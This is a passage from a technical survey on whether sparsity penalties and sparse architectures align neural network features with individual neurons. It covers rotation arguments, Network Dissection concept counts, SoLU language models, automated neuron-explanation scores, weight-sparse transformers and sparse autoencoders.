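Let A′ = RA and B′ = BRᵀ. Because RᵀR = I, the product B′A′ equals BA. The moved penalty is the ordinary penalty when written in terms of A′ and B′, so L_R(A, B) = L(A′, B′).

Gradient descent preserves this match. If G is the gradient of L with respect to A′, the gradient of L_R with respect to A is RᵀG. A step of size η changes A to A − ηRᵀG, and multiplying by R shows that A′ changes to A′ − ηG. The ordinary network would take the same step, and the same holds for B′. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, A and RA start with the same distribution. So A′ in the network with the moved penalty has the same distribution after every step as A in the ordinary network. A feature that would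 have aligned with neuron 1 aligns with the first row of R instead.

The argument also applies to the L1-penalised autoencoder of Lecomte and colleagues. If R were drawn at random, the autoencoder's encodings would lie along R's axes and be spread over many neurons.

The proof requires every other part of training to treat all directions alike. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) checks this for weight decay, initialisation and optimisers, and *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) gives a similar classification for rotations of a network's inputs. The table combines their results with the discussion of activation functions and dropout above.

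| Part of training | No preferred axes | Tied to the neuron axes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam |
| Initial weights | Independent Gaussian, equal variance | Uniform |
| Weight penalty | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
| Activation function | None, or tanh of the vector's length | ReLU, GELU, ordinary tanh |
| Noise | None | Dropout |

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) proves a related result for a reinforcement-learning method that describes each state by a vector of fixed length. Without a penalty, the method's loss doesn't depend on the choice of axes for these vectors. Because the length is fixed, penalties that treat all directions alike have no effect on training, but an L1 penalty still favours the axes. Fixing the length also stops the network from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations.

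Adding the penalty improved average performance in all 13 groups of tasks. That isn't evidence of alignment, because Nakshbandi and colleagues also proved that rotating the finished representation doesn't change the method's behaviour. The improvement must therefore come from a change in what the network learned.

### Competition from ReLU and Adam

When every other part of training is symmetric, the outcome can be derived algebraically, so running the experiment would mainly test the code. The experiment becomes informative when another part of training favours alignment with the neurons, but a negative result is then harder to interpret.

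A ReLU layer can prevent features from lying along R's axes. For a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions, the new axes are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU never outputs negative numbers, so no feature can lie along the second axis in either direction. With 24 neurons, the entries of a random axis all share one sign only about once in eight million draws. Features in such a network might therefore stay near the neurons even if the penalty were strong. If the ReLU were rotated along with the penalty, the proof would hold again, but the experiment would no longer separate the effects of the two. The tanh function that changes only a vector's length avoids the problem because it is a nonlinearity without special axes.

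Adam can reach R's axes, but it interferes in a different way. It scales each weight's step separately, so its steps don't rotate when the penalty does. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect in transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. A variant of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights kept the copies from diverging, so it would let an experimenter move a penalty without giving up adaptive step sizes.

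The penalty can also align features with neurons only if the data contain distinct features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions divide a circle of inputs into equal parts. If all inputs on the circle are equally common, each neuron's average activation is 1/π whichever way it points. Rotating all four preferred directions together therefore leaves the average L1 penalty unchanged, so minimizing the penalty doesn't favor one rotation over another.

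Researchers have moved the axes of an activation function, of dropout and, with OrthoAdam, of the optimiser, but nobody appears to have published the same test for an L1 activation penalty. An informative test would train three networks that differ only in their penalty (none, ordinary or moved) and measure how closely each network's features align with the neuron axes, R's axes and random axes. If features aligned with R's axes even though ReLU or Adam favoured the neuron axes, that would show that the penalty can align features. It would still be unclear how much of the alignment in the network with the ordinary penalty comes from the penalty, because there ReLU and Adam favour the same axes as the penalty does.

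## Rotating the units of image classifiers

In larger networks trained on photographs, researchers have usually rotated the activations after training instead of changing the training itself. These experiments grew out of a claim in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) that single neurons in the upper layers of image classifiers were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. If true, this would have made the neuron basis uninteresting.

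### Random directions and their top images

Szegedy and colleagues searched images held out from training for those that most activated a given neuron. These are the images x with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i. They then repeated the search with a random direction v in place of eᵢ. In networks trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron.

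They judged this by eye from about ten images per direction. The top images for one neuron were nearly all 2s, and its caption was sensitivity to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". The top images for one random direction were also 2s, and its caption was a "lower left loop". Both descriptions fit many handwritten 2s, so we learn little from either about what the direction responds to.

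Top images would look coherent along random directions even if every feature were perfectly aligned with a neuron. Suppose each image contains exactly one of 100 features, and each feature activates its own neuron at strength 1. Along a random direction v, an image's score is the entry of v for its feature's neuron. All the images with the highest-scoring feature tie for the highest score, so the top ten contain the same feature, just as they do for a neuron. The other 99 features move the score up or down, but this isn't visible in the top ten images. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis left the behaviour on all other inputs unexplained.

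### Counting concept detectors

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured responses over a whole labelled dataset instead. It combined five existing datasets into Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

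The networks studied are convolutional, so each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Each unit still counts as one axis, and a rotation mixes the units in the same way at every position.

To score a unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the region M above the threshold. For each concept, they compared M with the labelled region L using intersection over union:

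IoU = total area of M ∩ L / total area of M ∪ L,

with totals taken over all images that have labels of the same category. A perfect match gives 1. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The score for a layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the count.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked region and the concept each cover 0.5% of the area, a unit passes when about 7.7% of its marked region lies on the concept, though that is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The fixed size of the marked region also excludes concepts that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the area, because their IoU can't reach 0.04 even if one lies entirely inside the other. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking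 of networks.

A unit's bias barely affects this measure, whereas it does affect kurtosis and the score r that Jermyn and colleagues used. Lowering the bias leaves the same positions in the top 0.5%, as long as the unit still fires on more than 0.5% of positions. A penalty that only lowered biases would therefore not raise the count.

People hired online checked the automatic labels for an AlexNet that classified places. In conv5, the last convolutional layer, they found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect.

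Another test gave a far lower figure for AlexNet's conv5. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people judged whether synthetic images optimised to activate one unit resembled familiar objects. Fewer than 5% of units in conv5 or the next layer had consistently interpretable images, compared with 71.2% of output units. Texture and colour detectors could pass only the first test, and synthetic images are harder to recognise than patches of photographs. The share of interpretable units therefore means little unless it is compared with the share for another network, or another set of axes, on the same test.

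### Turning the axes gradually

Bau and colleagues compared the neuron axes with random ones. They took conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million photographs of 205 scene types, and drew a random rotation Q of its 256 dimensions. They also applied partial rotations Qᵅ, with α rising from 0 to 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, and Qᵅ makes a fraction α of each turn.

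For a random Q, the angles of these rotations are spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. A rotated unit's weight on its original unit therefore averages sin(πα)/(πα), which is 0.94 at α = 0.2, 0.76 at 0.4, 0.50 at 0.6, 0.23 at 0.8 and 0 at 1. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased, and at α = 1 it was 80% lower than in the neuron basis.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change accuracy if the next layer undoes the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

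Repeating the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets reduced the number of detectors in both. One rotated direction also fits the worry about top images. Its top images for the concept "head" looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

The rotation also corrects for chance matches. Each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts and only its best match counts, so some units will pass by luck, but rotated directions have just as many chances to pass.

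Part of the fall may come from counting only unique concepts. In the earlier example with 100 features, suppose each feature covers 0.5% of positions. Every random direction would then perfectly detect the feature with its largest entry, but some directions would detect the same feature. The 100 directions would detect only about 63 different features, a fall of 37% with no poor matches. The 80% fall is much larger, so many of the rotated directions probably matched no concept well. We would expect this if features vary in strength and occur together, because the top positions of a random direction then contain a mixture of features.

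### Dropout and batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues also repeated AlexNet's original training three times from new random weights and got similar counts. When they trained it without dropout in the fully connected layers, which come after conv5, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Dropout in those layers doesn't set any conv5 activations to zero, so this result doesn't test whether dropout can align features with the units it acts on.

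Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance over a batch of images. Adding it to every convolutional layer reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy rose slightly to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training.

This explanation is doubtful. Unlike full whitening, batch normalisation treats each unit separately and does not remove correlations between units, so it depends on the neuron axes itself. Biases are another possible explanation. Batch normalisation usually starts with a learned shift of zero, so a unit followed by a ReLU fires on roughly half of its inputs early in training. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, biases that started near zero often led to fewer monosemantic neurons than biases that started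 negative.

A search over rotations could at least show whether the missing concepts are still in the layer. Some rotation should restore much of the count if the features have only moved off the axes, but none will if the network never learned them.

### What caused the fall

The fall in the number of detectors is strong evidence that some directions match recognisable concepts better than others, and that the neuron axes are among the better ones. It doesn't show why. The classifiers had no L1 activation penalty, so that can't be the cause, but ReLU could be.

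ReLU could align features with units during training, as tanh aligned features with the axes it was applied along in Bird's autoencoders. ReLU could also affect the measurement after training, because its outputs are never negative and are often exactly zero. Rotating them removes both properties along with any alignment.

Rotating the units' weighted inputs before the ReLU would separate this effect on the measurement from real alignment. The count in the neuron basis would hardly change, because ReLU keeps positive values in the same order and the threshold depends only on the top 0.5%. Weighted inputs can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, so if the count still fell by about 80% after rotation, the zeros and lack of negative values in the ReLU outputs could not explain the fall.

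An untrained network shows how much of the gap comes from the architecture and the images. Bau and colleagues list rotated versions only for a trained network, but their AlexNet with random weights has the fewest detectors in their chart. Rotation can't remove more detectors than a network has, so an untrained network with few detectors must also have a small gap. Most of the trained network's gap must then arise during training, though ReLU could still be directing the training towards the axes.

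The ordinary AlexNet's count fell by 80% under rotation without an L1 penalty, so a large fall in an L1-penalised classifier would not by itself show that the penalty had an effect. Percentages can also hide a difference between a penalised network and its unpenalised twin. If rotation lowered the count from 60 to 12 in the penalised network and from 40 to 8 in the twin, both counts would fall by 80%, but the rotation gaps would be 48 and 32.

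The twin must also be trained on the same task and have the same width. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units increased the number of unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

### Stronger opponents than a random rotation

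A random direction mixes hundreds of units without regard to what they represent, so single units can easily outperform it even if the neuron axes are far from the best directions available.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched for more interpretable directions in an early layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They grouped images by their activation vectors using K-means clustering and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored a direction's interpretability by taking the five images that activate it most and averaging the similarity between every pair, as measured by a separate network. This index agreed reasonably well with human judgements for early layers and less well for later ones.

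The cluster directions scored higher than the 256 neurons, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also scored higher than directions from several standard methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance. A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored between the neurons and the clusters. Its best average was −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for the clusters, in arbitrary units.

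An index based on five top images has the same weakness as the comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. K-means also has an advantage because it groups images that the network represents similarly, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images are similar. Klindt and colleagues also had an algorithm predict which of two images would activate a direction more. The clusters remained more predictable than neurons even when the images came from the middle of the activation range, so their advantage wasn't limited to extreme images.

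But the clusters also beat the neurons in an untrained network. Similar photographs produce similar activations even with random weights, so a cluster can be coherent without representing a learned feature. Training changed the kind of similarity. Directions in the untrained network were easiest to predict from colour, while those in the trained network were easier to predict from the image's category. Other directions can therefore be more interpretable than the neurons, but it doesn't follow that training placed its features along directions other than individual neurons.

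Klindt and colleagues also found that neurons whose activity followed the layer's average less closely had a higher index. This fits the expectation that units which are often active alone are easier to interpret. But it is a correlation across neurons in one network, and responding to a rare feature might give a neuron both properties. The correlation doesn't show what would happen if a penalty forced neurons to be active alone.

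Cluster centres are generally not perpendicular, so replacing the neurons with them is not a rotation. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) proposes a method that searches for a rotation. It looks for axes where each position in an image activates very few coordinates after thresholding, ideally only one. The method needs no concept labels, so its result can serve as an optimal rotation and be compared with the neuron axes on Broden. If an L1 penalty had already aligned the features with the neurons, the search should find little to improve. As with kurtosis, the comparison should use images not used in the search.

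The search method also affects which properties are found. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular. On 28 artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, ICA recovered all three properties, while PCA missed angle. In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, ICA found all seven expected properties and PCA found five. In the second layer, PCA missed only the contrast between green and red.

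Dey and colleagues identified these properties by eye and warned that people more easily notice what they expect to see. They also didn't score the neurons on the same test, so the results don't establish that PCA or ICA directions are more interpretable than neurons. But the results do show that alignment depends on how we define a feature. An edge neuron may respond only to a particular angle, while ICA finds a direction along which the angle changes. The neuron is aligned with the feature if we define it as "edges at 45 degrees", but many neurons share the feature if we define it as "angle".

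### Scoring units without people

Broden limits the count to concepts that someone has labelled. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, avoided labels by automating a matching task first designed for people. The participant sees a set E⁺ of images that activate a unit strongly and a set E⁻ of images that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates the unit more.

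The automated version uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements. For a new image q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in E, and let Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻). If q⁺ is the strongly activating image and q⁻ the weakly activating one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks, and chance is 0.5.

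Across individual units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. People did better on the easy units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the hard units.

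Human checks on this scale take a lot of time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) automated written explanations of sparse autoencoder units for images and compared its procedure with 21 human participants. They saw five top-activating images for a unit, named the concept and then estimated the unit's activations. The study covered only two units, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, because even these took 25 minutes on average. Both were among the most active units, so they may have been easier than most.

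Because they didn't have to pay human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Wider layers tended to score higher, and more accurate models tended to score lower. They also trained a ResNet-50, whose score started well above chance, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, and then declined as accuracy improved.

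These trends could mislead someone comparing a penalised classifier with an otherwise identical unpenalised one. If the penalty slowed training or reduced accuracy, the score might rise even if no features had moved towards the axes. The two networks should therefore have the same accuracy, and it would help to plot the score against accuracy throughout training.

The score works for any direction in activation space, so one could also calculate its rotation gap, which might be negative even in a perfectly aligned layer. In the example with 100 features, the images that activate a neuron least can contain any of the other 99 features, so they have little in common. Along a random direction, the images with the lowest activations all contain one feature, and those with the highest all contain another. This makes the matching task easier for the random direction than for a neuron that represents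 exactly one feature.

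## Language models built to have sparse activations

The image classifiers above had no sparsity mechanism. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues built one into language models by changing the activation function in the MLP layers, where each token's vector passes from the transformer's residual stream through a wide layer of neurons and back. People could interpret more of the neurons in the changed models, but the ratings covered only the neurons' strongest activations.

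### How the function suppresses small values

An ordinary activation function such as GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input alone. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the factor depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The factors add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input reduces the output of all the others. For the input (4, 2, 1, 0), the factors are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the output is (3.32, 0.23, 0.04, 0). The second neuron's input is half of the first's, but its output is only 7% of the first's.

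Spreading a feature over several neurons also makes it weaker. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns them into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The aligned vector keeps 95% of its length and the spread one keeps 25%. SoLU resembles top-k selection, but it shrinks the smaller values instead of setting them to zero.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. At every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the resulting model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large, so the two kinds can be compared at nearly equal loss.

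### The blinded ratings

Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

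In the models with 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. With 240 neurons of each kind, the standard error of this difference is about 4 percentage points. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%. This difference is no larger than its standard error of about 9 points, so the ratings don't show whether SoLU had any effect at the largest size. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

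They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons fell about halfway between those of the other two models, so perhaps half of the improvement at that size came from the extra LayerNorm, which isn't a sparsity mechanism. Sixty neurons are too few to be sure of this, since a model at the midpoint would differ from either of the others by only about 1.4 standard errors.

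The comparison has two other limitations. First, Elhage and colleagues trained both models in each pair with the same settings and did not search for better ones. Jermyn and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone produced many more monosemantic neurons in toy networks, so an ordinary model trained differently might have scored higher. Second, all 660 rated directions were neurons, so the study does not measure the rotation gap for either kind of model.

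### Features that come back after the normalisation

The raters saw activations before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives them after it. This matters because LayerNorm rescales every vector to the same standard deviation. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One input gives a single neuron the value 4, and another gives four neurons the value 2 each, so both vectors have length 4. After SoLU their lengths are 3.5 and 0.9. LayerNorm (leaving out its learned factors) then gives both a length of 2.8, which undoes SoLU's suppression of the second vector relative to the first.

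A neuron active in both patterns has an activation of 3.5 in the first and 0.44 in the second, a ratio of eight to one. After LayerNorm, the values are 2.6 and 1.0. The raters' top examples would contain only the first pattern, though the second still has a substantial effect on later layers.

The softmax's denominator has no effect at all on what later layers receive. It divides the whole vector by one number, which LayerNorm cancels, so

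LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

Training with x·exp(x) would therefore give the same model (apart from numerical precision), but the activations before the LayerNorm would differ, and the same neuron might have different top examples.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate the activations when present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. To look for the second tier, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples from across its activation range. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit that pattern were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but he considered the effect too large to be an artefact.

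The raters' disagreements also suggest this. One of the three found roughly 20% against 60%, while the other two found 40% against 60%. The first rater was less willing to ignore weak activations, which SoLU shrinks before the raters see them.

### Why top examples are not enough

Rating a neuron by its top examples can miss most of its activity. Suppose a neuron responds to one feature with strength 1 and to 50 others with strength 0.2. Each feature appears on one token in 10,000, and no two appear together. In a million tokens, the strong feature appears about 100 times, so it accounts for all of the top 20 examples and the neuron passes. Yet that feature accounts for only 2% of the tokens on which the neuron fires, 9% of its total activation and a third of its total squared activation.

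If the other 50 responses had also had strength 1, the neuron would have failed. A score based on the top n examples uses only the n largest activations, so shrinking the other responses below that range improves the score as much as removing them would. This applies to any mechanism that shrinks activations, including an L1 penalty. We therefore need a second score from examples spread over the whole activation range, with activations measured where later layers receive them.

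Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active would usually be monosemantic in general. They later added that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, concluded from counterexamples that sparse architectures aren't enough to prevent polysemantic neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

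Some of the SoLU neurons passed a check that didn't depend on the examples that activated them most. The check used a neuron's output weights, which in a one-layer model show almost directly which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. A neuron that seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, made random mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely.

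### Scoring a written explanation

An automated score can also cover weak activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the explanations of GPT-2's neurons mentioned earlier. A language model then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

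Scores also depend on the choice of text. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, scores were generally low and fell with depth, but were more encouraging on a mixture of top-activating and random text. A high score on the mixture can come largely from predicting the strong activations.

Bills and colleagues also applied the method to directions other than neurons. They started from random directions, then alternated between having the model explain each direction and adjusting the direction to fit its explanation better. The scores of the random starting directions can serve as the chance level needed for a rotation gap, and the scores of the adjusted directions on fresh text can serve as a ceiling.

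We can estimate the chance level for a perfectly aligned layer by assuming that each of the 6,400 neurons in a layer of GPT-2's largest version represents one independent feature, and that all features have equal variance. A neuron's explanation can then reach a correlation of 1. A random direction v mixes all 6,400 features, so an explanation that names only the most important one can reach a correlation equal to the largest entry of v, which is about 0.05. If the features are aligned, the rotation gap should therefore be very large on random text. It should be smaller on top-activating text, because the strongest activations along v tend to share the feature with the largest entry. Real features aren't independent, which could raise the score of random directions further, so the chance level has to be measured in the same layer as the neurons.

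*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used the same scoring for other linear combinations of neurons, so several sets of axes can be compared on one scale. OpenAI reports in its summary of the project that training models with different activation functions improved their scores, and a sparse function was among those tested. The improvement could be credited to sparsity only if it held on random text and at equal loss.

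A good score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all and only the text that fits GPT-4's explanation of it, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour as the explanation implies. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

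### Sparse weights and sparse activations together

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured alignment by how much of a network a simple task needs. They trained small transformers on Python code, making both the weights and the activations sparse. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They also applied top-k selection to the activations, usually keeping the largest quarter by absolute value. They applied this selection to the neurons, the attention channels and what each layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

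OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* motivates sparse weights with the idea that a neuron with few connections should be easier to understand. Sparse weights also give the axes of the residual stream a special role, whereas an ordinary transformer's architecture hardly distinguishes them from other directions. A neuron that can read only a few coordinates can't easily use a feature spread over all 2,048.

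Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The selected nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit. Their main measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks.

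Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with equal pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One of its neurons is active on both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Whether this second neuron is monosemantic depends on whether we count the type of quotation mark as one feature or two. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models depended on them.

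Sparse weights lower edge counts for a reason unrelated to alignment. If ten neurons each read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 edges between them because nearly every weight is nonzero. If sparse weights leave each neuron only two of those inputs, the same 20 nodes have 20 edges, a fivefold drop with no change in the number of neurons. Counting nodes avoids this bias. In a dense model, edges grow roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a sixteenfold difference in edges corresponds to only a fourfold difference in nodes.

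### Separating the two kinds of sparsity

Gao and colleagues varied weight sparsity, activation sparsity and total size one at a time. With the other two fixed, some activation sparsity from top-k selection improved the tradeoff between circuit size and loss, but too much worsened it.

Making the weights sparser reduced circuit size but raised the loss. Only increasing the total number of parameters improved both. The sixteenfold difference at equal loss therefore can't be due to weight sparsity alone, because a sparse model has to be larger or train for longer to match a dense one. Gao and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Extra width could itself make features share neurons less, because the network has more neurons for the same features.

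The two kinds of sparsity also interact. With sparse weights, the models could keep more neurons active before their features became polysemantic, so the share of alignment attributed to each kind would depend on how sparse the weights already were. The clearest test would be to train four models, one for each combination of sparse or dense weights with or without top-k selection, and compare them at equal loss and width. In describing their main comparison, Gao and colleagues do not specify whether the dense model also kept only a quarter of its activations. If it didn't, the difference between the models reflects both mechanisms.

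They also found that kurtosis in the residual stream rose with weight sparsity, even though top-k selection doesn't act on the stream directly. All of these models used a version of Adam, so Adam alone doesn't explain the rise. The learning rate might explain it, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. Gao and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 1/√L₀, where L₀ measures how many weights are nonzero, so sparser models took larger steps.

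A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), scored individual weights instead of neurons. Its models included a sparse and a dense transformer trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the view that sparse weights help, but a weight can be easy to explain even if the neurons it connects have other functions through other weights. Gao and colleagues report that many neurons in their circuits, especially for complex tasks, remained polysemantic, though less so than in dense models.

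### Small circuits in an ordinary model

A dense model can also have small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model whose designers imposed no sparsity on its weights or activations. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, for example "are" after "The parents". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms. For a circuit C in a model M, faithfulness is

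F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(C) is the result when every node outside C stays at its average activation, and m(∅) is the result when all nodes do. A good circuit has F close to 1, and the nodes outside it, tested alone, have F close to 0.

About 200 MLP neurons came close to both values, making the circuit as small as those Arora and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had assumed the autoencoder circuits would be much smaller. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work for two reasons. First, researchers had often measured an MLP layer's output, after its last weight matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Second, they had chosen nodes with integrated gradients, which estimates each node's influence by averaging gradients over many intermediate activations. With this method,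 neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs only one gradient calculation.

The hundredfold difference resembles a rotation gap, since the outputs carry the neurons' information to the rest of the model along axes where the MLP applies no activation function. The comparison is inexact because the last matrix also compresses 14,336 neurons into 4,096 coordinates. But the difference fits a simple estimate of how many neurons unaligned features would require. If a layer stored the subject's grammatical number along a random direction and later layers read it along the same direction, the best 200 neurons would carry only about 11% of the signal, and carrying 90% would take about 6,400.

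Two hundred neurons is still a lot for distinguishing singular from plural, even spread over 32 layers. The features are therefore at best partially aligned with individual neurons, meaning each has a few large entries. The circuits are also weak evidence of monosemanticity, because the test sentences follow fixed templates and a neuron in the circuit could do something unrelated on other text.

There is better evidence for some neurons. Studying questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found one neuron whose automatic description mentioned state capitals. Rescaling its activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. This shows that a single neuron in a dense model can have such an effect, but they chose this neuron because it had the highest influence in its group, so it may not be typical.

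Given these results, a comparison between a sparse model and its dense twin should use neuron activations in the twin's circuits and search for circuits equally well in both models, since a poor search makes a circuit look larger than it needs to be. Gao and colleagues largely met both conditions by including individual neurons and retuning their search for every model and task. But their edge counts also include the residual stream's coordinates, where a dense model's features may be spread out even if its neurons are well aligned. The sixteenfold difference could therefore come mostly from the residual stream. Counting the MLP neurons in each circuit separately would show how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

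## Scoring the units of sparse autoencoders one by one

With a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity mechanism acts outside the network under study, which keeps its ordinary training. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes unit activations z = f(Wh + b), where f is a ReLU or a selection rule, and reconstructs h as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where dⱼ is the decoder vector of unit j and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, either with an L1 penalty on z or with top-k selection applied to it.

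A sparse autoencoder's decoder vectors can point in any direction, so features no longer have to lie along the network's own neurons. Researchers hope that each feature will instead align with one unit of the autoencoder. As with neurons, splitting a feature between two units raises the L1 penalty, and under top-k selection the second unit takes up one of the k active units that another feature could have used.

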